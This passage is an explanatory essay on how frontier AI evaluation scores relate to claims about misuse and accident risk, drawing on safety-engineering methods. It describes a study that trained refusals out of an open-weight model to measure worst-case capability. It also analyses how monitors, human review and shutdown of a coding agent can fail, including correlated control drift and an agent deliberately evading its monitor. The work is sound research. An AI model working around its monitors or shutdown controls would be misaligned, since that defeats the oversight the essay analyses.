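# Validity of formal models of misuse and accident risk in frontier AI evaluations

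## From a test score to a claim about risk

Frontier AI evaluations test the most capable current AI models and the products built on them. Developers, government institutes and specialist firms run these tests before a model or product is released. A test might measure how many hacking exercises an AI model solves, or how well it spots mistakes in a laboratory protocol. Developers, evaluators and regulators then use the result to support a claim about real-world harm. A risk model connects the result to the claim by giving an explicit account of how harm could come about, usually with probabilities. Test scores don't measure deaths or financial losses, so the claim depends on the assumptions a risk model would contain even when nobody writes one out.

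An AI model is the trained network, and an AI system is that network together with its tools, interface, safeguards and permissions. Harm from either can result from misuse, when a person causes it deliberately, or from an accident, when nobody using or running the AI system intended it. Developers' decisions about safeguards already depend partly on capability tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the developers' industry body, every member firm has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Such frameworks set capability thresholds, and crossing one can trigger extra safeguards.

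OpenAI publicly made an inference of this kind when it released gpt-oss, an open-weight AI model, which anyone can download and alter. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers imitated an attacker by training gpt-oss further on 264 "capture-the-flag" exercises, puzzles in which the solver breaks into deliberately weak software to find a hidden string. They then tested it on professional-level exercises held back from training, and on five simulated networks where an attacker has to chain many steps together. On the professional exercises, the retrained model did slightly better than the original, within the margin of error, and worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" danger level. On the simulated networks, every AI model scored zero unless the testers gave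 hints. From these results and a parallel set in biology, the researchers concluded that the release added only a small marginal risk, and the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

They hedged this by calling the results noisy, leaving the final determination of risk to a wider process, and admitting that they treated evaluation scores as the only thing that affects marginal risk. They also argued that a poor score is stronger evidence than a good one, since an AI model that fails these exercises probably lacks skills that an autonomous attack would need. That seems right, but concluding from a poor score that a model adds little risk still depends on several facts about the world that the exercises don't measure.

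Risk also depends on who has access to a model, what they attempt, what defenders do and how much harm a successful attack causes. Wallace and colleagues described a skilled attacker with a seven-figure computing budget who could not build a comparable AI model from scratch, but it remains unclear how many such attackers there are. Others can also use what these attackers make, since, as the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out, people can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, share copies and run them without monitoring. Some attackers may not need the skills being tested, and a gang that lives off fraudulent emails may gain plenty from a model that fails every exercise in the set. The exercises also have no defender. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per exercise to reach a 75% success rate on the professional set, which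 might suit someone searching public source code at leisure but would probably deter someone trying to stay unseen on a live network. Finally, solving an exercise harms nobody, so a score does not measure how much harm a real attack would do.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk, which this inference conflates. A hazard is a potential source of harm, harm is the damage itself, and risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the same definitions of hazard and risk when it applies conventional safety engineering to frontier AI. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the classic example of the difference between hazard and risk. The ocean is a hazard to any vessel, but crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than on the *Queen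 Elizabeth*.

A risk scenario is one path from a hazard to a harm, including its actors, steps and target. For gpt-oss, a criminal group might download the weights, remove the model's refusals, use it to help exploit a hospital's outdated mail server, evade the hospital's monitoring and lock the patient records. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say a scenario should list its preconditions, put the events in causal order and mark every point where a barrier could hold or fail.

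Baseline risk is the estimated risk if the actors did not use AI, and uplift is the change in success, volume or harm that access to AI brings. Wallace and colleagues measured something narrower, the difference between gpt-oss and existing AI models. The choice of comparison matters because small increases can compound. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 10% over the one before, each increase could pass as small, but the final risk would be about 2.6 times the starting level. Wallace and colleagues recognized this problem and urged developers to look at absolute risk as well.

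Kaplan and Garrick's own definition of risk starts from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer to the first question is a scenario *s*, with a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. Risk is then the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) records that the nuclear industry and its American regulator, in particular, have used this definition. In a footnote to the original paper, Kaplan and Garrick remark that the pairs of scenario and damage, without their probabilities, are the hazard. Somebody who shows that an AI model could help with a terrible attack has therefore described a hazard but not how likely it is. Touzet and colleagues similarly complain that developers tend to stop at capability scores, which are only inputs to a risk model.

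Filling in the middle column takes judgement. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence. If a basket holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 and one is drawn blind after mixing, "probability 0.632" means the confidence a person has in drawing 632 or lower. In these terms, the share of exercises that gpt-oss solves is a frequency, and running more exercises cannot turn it into the probability that somebody uses the model to cripple a hospital next year.

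### A calculation with four numbers

The simplest possible risk model multiplies four quantities. Suppose 100 actors each make 2 attempts a year, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and a success does $1 million of damage:

100 × 2 × 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $10,000,000 a year

That gives 200 attempts, 10 successes and an expected loss of $10 million a year. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, from an engineering textbook, also uses money per year as a unit.

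| Quantity | Value | What determines it | Does a capability evaluation bear on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | Who has access and wants to do harm | No |
| Attempts per actor per year | 2 | Time, money, fear of arrest | Slightly, if it records speed and cost |
| Chance of success | 5% | Skill, tools, the target's defences | Yes, in part |
| Damage per success | $1 million | The victim, and how fast it recovers | No |

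Even the 5% is only loosely linked to a test score. If an attack has five steps, each with a 55% chance of success once the earlier ones have worked, the whole attack succeeds about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). If AI raises one step to 80%, the whole attack succeeds 7.3% of the time and the expected loss rises to about $14.6 million a year, an uplift of roughly $4.6 million. A well-chosen test might detect that change. But if AI leaves every step as hard as before and draws in another 100 people who would never have tried, the expected loss doubles to $20 million and no test score changes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of published cyberattack risk models that estimate AI's effect on all four quantities.

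The product also leaves out the spread of possible losses. If the 200 attempts were independent, successes would vary around ten with a standard deviation of about three, and annual losses would usually fall between $4 million and $16 million. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because attackers learn from failures, as Touzet and colleagues note, and attempts that rely on the same software flaw may succeed together. A 1% yearly chance of a single billion-dollar disaster also has an expected loss of $10 million, but no sensible regulator would treat it as the same problem. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick reject "probability times consequence" in favour of "probability and consequence". They represent risk as a curve showing the probability of reaching each level of damage.

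### The forms a risk model takes

Analysts have more structured tools than a row of multiplications.

- A fault tree starts from the harm, say a hospital network down for a week, and works backwards through AND and OR gates to the combinations of failures that could produce it.
- An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, such as the release of the weights, and branches wherever a defence can hold or fail.
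- A Bayesian network is a graph of variables (the attacker's resources, the AI model's capability, the target's weaknesses) with arrows for dependence and probabilities at each node. New evidence about one variable revises the estimates for others.
- Control-structure analysis, in the version called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), maps who or what controls a process and what feedback they receive. Analysts then look for control actions that could lead to harm, including cases where no component has broken.
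- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.
- A proof establishes mathematically that a system cannot do some specified thing, relative to a formal description of the system and its world. If the description leaves out the door the attacker uses, the proof stands and the harm happens anyway.

People disagree most about the last two. Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case cannot replace scenario mapping, because its writer looks for the minimum evidence that supports a claim of safety and may never examine failures outside the argument. Feakins and colleagues favor safety cases but object to how AI researchers write them. They say too many argue from tests at the time of deployment, whereas an aircraft maker would argue from decisions made throughout the design. Touzet and colleagues also consider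 provably safe AI an urgent need, while Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with large neural networks because they have had trouble with much simpler software. The skeptical view seems stronger for open-weight releases, because a useful proof would have to cover whatever others later do to the weights.

### Four kinds of validity

A risk model of any form needs a source for its numbers. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of a result.

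Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. When gpt-oss failed hacking exercises, it often mismanaged its time, misused its tools or gave up on a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to weak general skill at long tasks rather than a specific lack of hacking knowledge. A low score on "cyber capability" therefore partly reflects this general weakness, which better software around the AI model might fix. Choosing tasks that reflect real attacks also helps validity. Google DeepMind (2025) analysed over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, sorted them into seven types and looked for the stages where AI could most reduce the resources an attacker needs. It used this analysis to build a benchmark of 50 challenges.

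A test has internal validity if its result has the cause that the testers think it has. The gpt-oss agent could browse the web, where many solutions to old exercises are published. Wallace and colleagues blocked the sites that carried these solutions and saw no cheating afterwards. Without the block, a high score might have shown only that the agent was good at searching. Their claim that further training improved the agent on professional exercises is weaker, because the gain was within the margin of error.

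External validity is whether a result carries over to other targets, people and conditions. The gpt-oss study acknowledges that its simulated networks were simpler than a real company's. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for cyber capabilities, notes in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that many benchmarks use documented vulnerabilities, synthetic targets or known solutions. Irregular instead tests AI models against real, widely used systems with their production defences on. Success rates there remain low, but each success means that an AI model broke into something people use.

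Predictive validity is the degree to which scores forecast later outcomes. Testing this would mean comparing the judgement of "small marginal risk" for gpt-oss with what attackers later did with it, but no such record exists for the worst outcomes. The available evidence does show that AI cyber capabilities changed quickly. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put average success on apprentice-level cyber tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported significant improvement on multi-step attack simulations, the kind of task on which every AI model in the gpt-oss study had scored zero without hints. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out, however, that as AI models solve more of the established benchmarks, it becomes harder to tell what level of real-world risk the scores imply.

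### Three substitutions

Much of what goes wrong between test and claim comes from swapping something hard to examine for something easier.

A claim about risk can go wrong by treating the AI model alone as the hazard. On a set of long-form questions about making biological weapons, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues trained away the refusals, gave it a browser and trained it further on biology, it beat their approximate expert baseline of 20%. The zero accurately measured the model as released, but the hazard also included the browser and a person who could pay for more training. The gap between the model and the hazard can be even wider for accidents, because a model that merely gives bad advice in a chat window can erase a company's records once someone lets it delete files.

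Readers can mistake a risk model's output for a measurement. The $10 million above is the product of four assumptions. Hospitals would patch their servers after the first few attacks, so the 5% might soon be out of date. Jackson and colleagues find that most current risk models are similarly static, with one likely attack path and a defender who never adapts. The list of scenarios is also incomplete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 analysis of American nuclear plants, worried about accidents nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a scenario called "other" and asking what probability it deserved, given that nothing of the kind had happened yet. That works reasonably well for reactors with years of operation behind them, but a newly released AI system has so little history that the absence of such an event is very weak evidence.

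The assumed deployment is also mistaken for the actual one. A risk estimate depends on deployment assumptions, which state who will use an AI system and with what access, safeguards and surroundings. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss with a basic browser and terminal, and acknowledged that more elaborate scaffolding, or teaming it with other AI models, could raise its performance. People who download gpt-oss are free to do either. The cyber tests compare gpt-oss only with o3, and this comparison has the same weakness. OpenAI runs o3 on its own servers and can cut off a user it catches attacking someone, but it can't cut off someone running gpt-oss on a private machine. An attacker might well prefer gpt-oss for that reason, even though it is slightly weaker.

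## Locating the hazard and modelling accidents

Anyone who builds a risk model has to decide whether the hazard that starts each scenario is the AI model, the AI system around it, or the whole situation in which somebody uses it. The choice determines which evidence is relevant. If the hazard is the AI model, tests of what it will say and do provide most of the evidence needed to estimate the risk. If it is the whole situation, the analyst also needs to know about email filters, access to laboratories and the people who approve an agent's actions.

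### Is safety a property of the AI model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at an AI model alone. Their main example is phishing, where a fraudulent email tricks someone into opening a malicious link or file. The text of the email can be harmless, such as a note that a project deadline is close and the details are attached. The harm comes from the attachment, which the model that wrote the email had no access to. To reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all, including for marketing and other legitimate uses. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be outside the model, in email scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses.

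They say the same about biology. Someone trying to grow a pathogen would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology, so an AI model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it gave no help. This example seems weaker than the phishing one, because an assistant that won't write emails is useless, whereas very few people would miss some specialised knowledge of dangerous viruses.

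Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They originally listed non-consensual intimate imagery too, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that an AI model can't tell whether the person in the picture consented. They added that refusing to generate any nudes is still a worthwhile tradeoff, while refusing to write any emails is hard to justify. This concession appears in a footnote, but it is important because it replaces a principle with a tradeoff. Building a refusal into the AI model makes sense when the legitimate uses it blocks are worth little compared with the harm it prevents.

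Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that developers should sometimes intervene on the AI model and sometimes on the system or its deployment. He wrote that finding the best place takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding either level don't help. The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor are asking whether facts about an AI model can settle whether its use is safe, while O'Keefe is asking where a developer should act. Testing a model is still worthwhile even though good results don't guarantee that its use will be safe.

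Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an analyst can infer almost nothing about phishing losses from an AI model's ability to write persuasive emails without also knowing about the filters, criminals and victims involved. Their argument would be weaker if a single AI system ran the whole operation, because the system would then handle the malicious file as well as the email. But an attacker could still withhold the file and ask the system only for the text.

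O'Keefe's argument is stronger for openly released weights. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the ability to monitor users a notable potential advantage of closed release. They think monitoring is much easier than building safety into the AI model, because an analyst can judge an account on hundreds of queries instead of one. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) sorts capability controls into three layers: the training data, the weights, and the guardrails around the deployed system. It recommends combining them because each fails in different ways. Once the weights are public, people can run the AI model without the guardrails and, as with gpt-oss, train the refusals away. The developer's most durable choice is what the AI model knows and can do, which it has to decide before release.

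Even then, the amount of harm depends on more than the AI model's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the marginal risk of open AI models, meaning the risk they add to what existing technology already allows, was low for automated vulnerability detection and substantial for non-consensual intimate imagery. The AI models were open in both cases, but the existing tools and defences differed. The judgement about vulnerability detection dates from early 2024 and would need to be redone, because AI models have since become much better at hacking. A risk model for an open release should therefore treat the AI model's capabilities as a hazard that can move between settings, and include a separate scenario for each kind of setting it might reach.

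### The engineering version of the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and noted that others had already made the point about accidents. The best known of these is the engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that safety is a property of a system rather than its components, so making each component reliable isn't enough to make the system safe. According to *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts her method to AI systems that learn by trial and error, she attributes accidents to inadequate control, whereas older methods attributed them to a chain of component failures. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) likewise says her method is concerned with components that are each working "as designed."

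Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, give the example of an AI agent that manages a calendar with three tools, which list events, change events and send emails. Its user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in an email telling colleagues about the change. The calendar tool returns the correct entry, the email tool delivers the message, and the clash is resolved, so testing each tool separately would find no fault.

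In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) applied this way of thinking to AI. She first objected to treating "aligned" as a synonym for "safe". Alignment means that an AI system does what people want, which an engineer would call a system requirement. Safety engineering deals with the harm a system can do to its surroundings, even when it meets its requirements, so an aligned system still needs a risk assessment.

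Khlaaf concluded on technical grounds that two borrowed methods, fault trees and tables that list the ways each part can fail, don't suit AI-based systems. Engineers can measure how often a valve or a circuit fails, because hardware wears out or breaks at random and leaves a record. Software fails systematically, which means that a design flaw causes a failure whenever the right circumstances come up, and only a change to the design removes it. A failure rate measured under one set of circumstances is therefore little help in predicting the rate under another. The problem is worse for trained networks, because their design sets the learning process but not what the network learns from it.

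Khlaaf proposed instead that assessors begin with an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a vehicle should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city in the rain. For AI, assessors would specify the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm could reach them, the protected groups it might affect and the assets at stake. A general-purpose AI model would need a separate assessment for each intended use. Khlaaf points out that aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs rather than a "generic" vehicle.

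This is sound advice for a hospital that buys an AI system, but it is harder to follow for a company that sells one to everybody. The company can't list every use, and criminals won't stay within the domain the company specifies. Khlaaf's approach also doesn't settle how to quantify risk. She says that novel AI failures are hard to quantify in the way that works for industrial control equipment, yet her risk index still multiplies a hazard's probability by its severity, the product that Kaplan and Garrick rejected.

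### Three safeguards and one shared cause

The trouble with fault trees is easiest to see in the arithmetic. Suppose an agent has access to a company's customer database, and the harm at the top of the tree is that it erases the records. Three safeguards stand in the way: a sandbox that limits what the agent can reach, an automated monitor that blocks suspicious actions, and a person who approves risky commands. Each fails 1 time in 100 when the agent attempts something destructive. The records are lost only if all three fail, so the safeguards meet at an AND gate. If the failures are independent, the tree multiplies them:

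0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That is one in a million. If any single failure were enough to lose the records, an OR gate would combine the failures instead, and the probability would be about 3%.

Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables all three at once. Each safeguard still fails 1 time in 100, but the calculation needs two terms, one for the shared cause and one for three separate failures that happen to coincide:

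(0.05 × 0.01) + (0.95 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.0005

The new estimate is about 5 in 10,000, which is 500 times the original. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, and this changes which improvements are worth making.

| Arrangement | If failures are independent | If 5% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three safeguards, each failing 1 time in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 5 in 10,000 |
| Four safeguards, each failing 1 time in 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 5 in 10,000 |
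| Three safeguards, each failing 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 5 in 100,000 |

Adding a fourth safeguard would barely reduce the risk unless the shared cause did not affect it. Reducing the shared portion from 5% to 1% would bring the risk down to about 1 in 10,000 without making any single safeguard more reliable. An evaluator who tests each safeguard separately can measure the three failure rates of 1 in 100, but not the 5% shared portion. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the risk that all three safeguards fail together could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 100. To narrow that range, the evaluator would have to test the safeguards together, under the conditions most likely to weaken all of them.

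Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, describe how such a cause could arise inside an AI company. They analysed a coding agent at a generic frontier developer reconstructed from public documents. The developer's safety team, leadership and platform staff set the agent's instructions and sandbox, the rules for reviewing its code, and the thresholds for monitoring alerts. Over several months, staff might grant exceptions to the sandbox, delete monitoring rules that never catch anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all result from the same pressures and all weaken the controls. Carlucci and colleagues call this correlated control drift. They inferred it from how the controls depend on one another and haven't confirmed that it happens at any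 real company.

An analyst can add a shared cause to a fault tree as an extra box. Without that box, the arithmetic is correct but rests on the false assumption that the parts fail independently. A good reliability engineer would question that assumption straight away, but someone still has to think of the shared cause and estimate what fraction of the failures it causes. Accidents in which no part fails are harder to represent in a fault tree.

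### Control-structure analysis of a coding agent

STPA, Leveson's form of control-structure analysis, is a method for finding those accidents. Carlucci and colleagues used it on the same coding agent, which writes and runs code inside the company that built it. The analysis has five steps.

1. The analysts state the losses, the hazards and the boundary of the system. Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary around the developer's organisation and listed six losses, including the loss of human control over its code or infrastructure. They then identified eight hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions outside are at their worst. One of the eight is that the safeguards don't match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the AI model in use. Turning this round produces a constraint, that the safeguards must always match or exceed those capabilities.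 A further constraint says what to do if they don't: detect the mismatch, then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the AI model.

2. They draw the control structure. This one has three controllers: a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. Commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The agent appears in two roles, because it takes instructions from people and also acts on the company's code.

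3. They look for unsafe control actions. For every command, the analysts consider what happens if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it when it does harm, if it comes too early or too late, and if it stops too soon or goes on too long. One of the commands available to the oversight team shuts down a running copy of the agent. It becomes unsafe if the team gives it after the agent has already produced harmful output.

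4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about. In one scenario, the oversight team recognises the need for a shutdown but has to go through an approval process that takes too long. In another, the warning exists but sits in a queue before anyone reads it.

5. They write safety requirements that would prevent these scenarios. Both explanations for the late shutdown point to the same one: the time from warning to shutdown must be shorter than the time the agent needs to do serious damage.

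According to the public documents, human review happens about 30 minutes after an agent finishes its work. Suppose an agent can make a destructive change in ten minutes. The monitor flags the change, the reviewer reads the alert on schedule, and the shutdown command works, but the damage is already done. A fault tree with boxes for "monitor fails", "reviewer misses alert" and "shutdown fails" would show no failure. An analyst could add a box for a late shutdown, but nothing in the method prompts her to, whereas STPA makes her consider the timing of every command.

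Carlucci and colleagues also rejected fault trees because they assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. For gradual change they used a companion method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which traces how ordinary variation in routine work can combine into an accident. In this part of the study they identified the correlated drift described above, as well as a feedback loop in the code. The agent reads the existing codebase before it writes anything new, so each change it makes becomes part of what it reads next time. After some months, the tests and documentation increasingly reflect the agent's own judgement, and any systematic bias it has may end up in the tests that should catch it. Testing the AI model before deployment couldn't reveal this problem, because it develops only after people have used the agent for a while.

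Neither method produces a probability. *RL-STPA* notes that STPA is a worst-case method, so it shows that a state could lead to a loss without estimating how often the state occurs or how often a loss would follow. Carlucci and colleagues had further reasons not to add their own numbers. Cyberattack analysts have decades of records and a standard way to break attacks into steps, but there is no agreed breakdown for loss of control. Loss of control has also never happened on a catastrophic scale, and tests of whether AI models are inclined to misbehave are still too immature to use as inputs. The researchers declined even to rank their hazards because estimates from the public record would give a false impression of precision.

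Omitting estimates is honest, but it leaves the developer with a list of things that could go wrong and no way of choosing among them. Touzet and colleagues argue more generally that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs between risks, costs and benefits. The list also depends heavily on who draws it up. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly produce different control structures and hazards from the same documents. They also say that using one instance of a large language model to generate candidate loss scenarios and another to group them may have skewed what they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* takes up this problem by treating an AI hazard-analysis tool as a safety-relevant system and applying STPA to it.

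The study is also limited, particularly for frontier AI, because its functional resonance analysis assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately worked around its monitor would violate that assumption, so a developer worried about such an agent would need a risk model that includes an adversary.

### Bands in place of point estimates

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, think that assessors should quantify AI risks despite the missing records. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, the method of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, to estimate the probability of each sequence of events that could damage a reactor's core. The researchers accept that the method would have to be adapted for AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers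 and combine their failure rates, but can't divide a neural network so neatly. An AI system might also develop ways of failing that its designers never anticipated. The researchers write that, to a traditional risk assessor, this is like analysing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

Their procedure therefore starts from what they call aspects of an AI system. These include its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do, such as sending emails or running code. The assessor works through a taxonomy of aspects and considers what harm each could contribute to. This should turn up hazards that someone working from a list of familiar worries would miss. It also makes the assessor look beyond the AI model, because affordances depend on the tools and permissions people give the system.

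Next, the assessor connects each aspect to harm through a risk pathway, a causal chain that can be traced in either direction. For the coding agent, a pathway might begin with its permission to change production code. The agent writes a faulty update, the reviewer trusts its explanation and approves the change, the company installs it everywhere, and a hospital that relies on the software can't reach its records. The assessor then looks for evidence about each link. Some of it comes from tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave, and some from earlier deployments of comparable systems.

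Assessors assign each pathway a band for likelihood and another for severity. Each band typically spans an order of magnitude, such as a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card for the whole AI system. The results are absolute estimates of risk, not comparisons with earlier releases.

The support for a band comes mostly from how the assessor arrives at it. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors break a scenario into parts, compare each part with reference examples on a common scale, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind every judgement. They also point to established interval methods, such as probability bounds analysis, which carry a range through a calculation instead of a single value. With the assumptions written down, a reader can see which one to challenge, which is hard to do when a developer merely calls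 a risk "low". Reference examples help two assessors mean the same thing by "unlikely", though both could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

Probability bands can widen quickly when assessors combine them. Suppose a pathway has three steps, and each has a probability between 1% and 10%, given that the earlier steps have happened. The probability of the whole pathway is then between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. If the assessor rated each step without considering whether the others had happened, that range is too narrow, because the steps could share a cause, and the upper limit would then be 10%. Assessors may have to choose between a band too wide to help with a decision and a narrower one that relies on an unchecked assumption of independence.

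Carlucci and colleagues would presumably say that bands for loss of control are opinions presented as estimates. They would have a point about a permanent, worldwide loss of control, because no reference example is comparable. The hospital pathway has more evidence available, because a software company has records of how often its reviewers approve faulty code and how long its outages last, and it could run trials to measure how much an agent's explanations influence a reviewer. Bands seem defensible where most of a pathway has evidence of this kind. STPA could identify the pathways, including those in which no component fails, and the company's records could support the bands.

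### Proofs about a described world

Wisakanto and colleagues say that the most dependable quantitative assurances about advanced AI would be provable ones. Guaranteed safe AI, a research programme that David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, aims to produce them. It has three parts, which Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber discuss in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system's behaviour satisfies the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

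Doshi and colleagues did something similar on a very small scale with their calendar agent. They first used an adapted form of STPA to derive the requirement that emails about a meeting should contain no private information unless the user has authorised it. "Private information" is too vague to check, so they replaced this requirement with a rule about data. All details of an event are private from people who aren't attending it, anything derived from private data is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. Another rule requires the agent to email every attendee immediately after changing an event.

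The researchers then described the tools, the messages and the privacy labels in Alloy, a language for writing precise logical descriptions of systems. Alloy's analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length for one that breaks a rule. Without restrictions on the agent, it quickly found sequences in which private data left by email. With the restrictions in place, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. This is stronger evidence than a thousand successful trial runs, because the search covers every sequence within its limits, not just those a tester happened to try. The researchers didn't need to prove anything about the language model at the agent's centre, because their design has a separate program check each tool call before it goes ahead. They had not yet built that program.

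The guarantee depends on correct labels. If the calendar tags the medical appointment as "public", the email can disclose it without violating any rule, and the proof remains correct. Doshi and colleagues recognise this. They think a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but say that tools from an open market would need some further mechanism, such as certification. Critics of guaranteed safe AI make the same objection on a much larger scale, arguing that a proof covers only the description of the world it is given. A calendar can be described by a few kinds of event and a few things one can do with them, but no comparable description exists of how a pathogen spreads through a city or how a frightened population would respond. Khlaaf's point about learned behaviour adds to the difficulty, because formal methods assume that engineers can work out what a system will do from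 its design.

Supporters can answer that a description needn't be complete to be useful. It can be deliberately pessimistic, so that the proof holds for every outcome within a wide range, and it gives outsiders a written set of assumptions to challenge. Engineers can also limit how much the description has to cover. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with a single task because they think precise safety requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose one, and they are willing to give up some autonomy and usefulness for a guarantee. Touzet and colleagues add that proofs don't have to cover everything. They examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the rest.

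These are good answers for an agent whose every action passes through a gate that its operator controls. A proof that the agent can't delete the customer database is useful, even if it doesn't cover the quality of the agent's advice. The answers are much less convincing for harms that depend on what people do. If an AI system gives a laboratory worker bad instructions, the worker carries out the dangerous step at a bench, where no program can check it first, and a specification would have to anticipate what the worker does next. A pessimistic description could allow for anything the worker might do, but then only an AI system that gave no laboratory advice would pass.

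## Modelling people who intend harm

Engineers developed fault trees and STPA to analyse harm that nobody intends. These methods suit misuse poorly, because an attacker chooses what to try, studies the defences first and switches to another route when a defender blocks one. If a company installs a better email filter, for example, criminals may well spend more time attacking its servers. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, contrast natural and engineering hazards with terrorists and hostile states, who can observe a country's weaknesses.

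### Two routes to the same records

Suppose a criminal can reach a hospital's patient records through a fraudulent email, which works 40% of the time, or through an outdated server, which works 35% of the time. The hospital then closes the email route completely. An analyst who treats the choice of route as a coin toss would average the two chances:

Before: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 35% = 37.5%

After: 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 35% = 17.5%

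By this calculation, the hospital has more than halved the chance of a successful attack. But a criminal who picks the better route succeeds 40% of the time before the change and 35% afterwards, because he switches to the server. The improvement is 5 percentage points instead of 20. Even a perfect email defence can't lower his success rate by more than the gap between the best route and the next best.

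The mistake can also lead the hospital to buy the wrong defence. Suppose it could spend the same money making both routes harder, which would cut each to 25%.

| Defence | Success if the route is a coin toss | Success if the attacker picks the better route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 40% |
| Close the email route | 17.5% | 35% |
| Cut both routes to 25% | 25% | 25% |

The coin toss favours closing the email route, while an attacker who chooses makes it better to strengthen both.

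Attackers also have to notice the change, because a criminal who keeps sending emails after the hospital has closed that route will fail. If half of the email attackers notice and move to the server, their average success rate is 17.5%, which happens to match the coin toss. The analyst therefore needs to know how quickly attackers learn about a defence and what they do next, which can't be learned by testing the defence alone.

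The same arithmetic applies to safeguards on AI models. A developer that makes its model refuse all help with hacking closes one route for attackers. The benefit is at most the difference between the help that model would have given an attacker and the help available from the next best option, which might be a rival's model, an open-weight model or a human accomplice.

### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

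The best-documented case of this mistake comes from American biodefence. In April 2004, a presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. According to the National Research Council, DHS completed its first assessment in January 2006 and published the report that October. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio et al., 2008) reports that the contractor, Battelle Memorial Institute, assessed 27 natural pathogens and one engineered, multidrug-resistant strain of anthrax. DHS wanted a ranking of these 28 agents to guide its spending on countermeasures.

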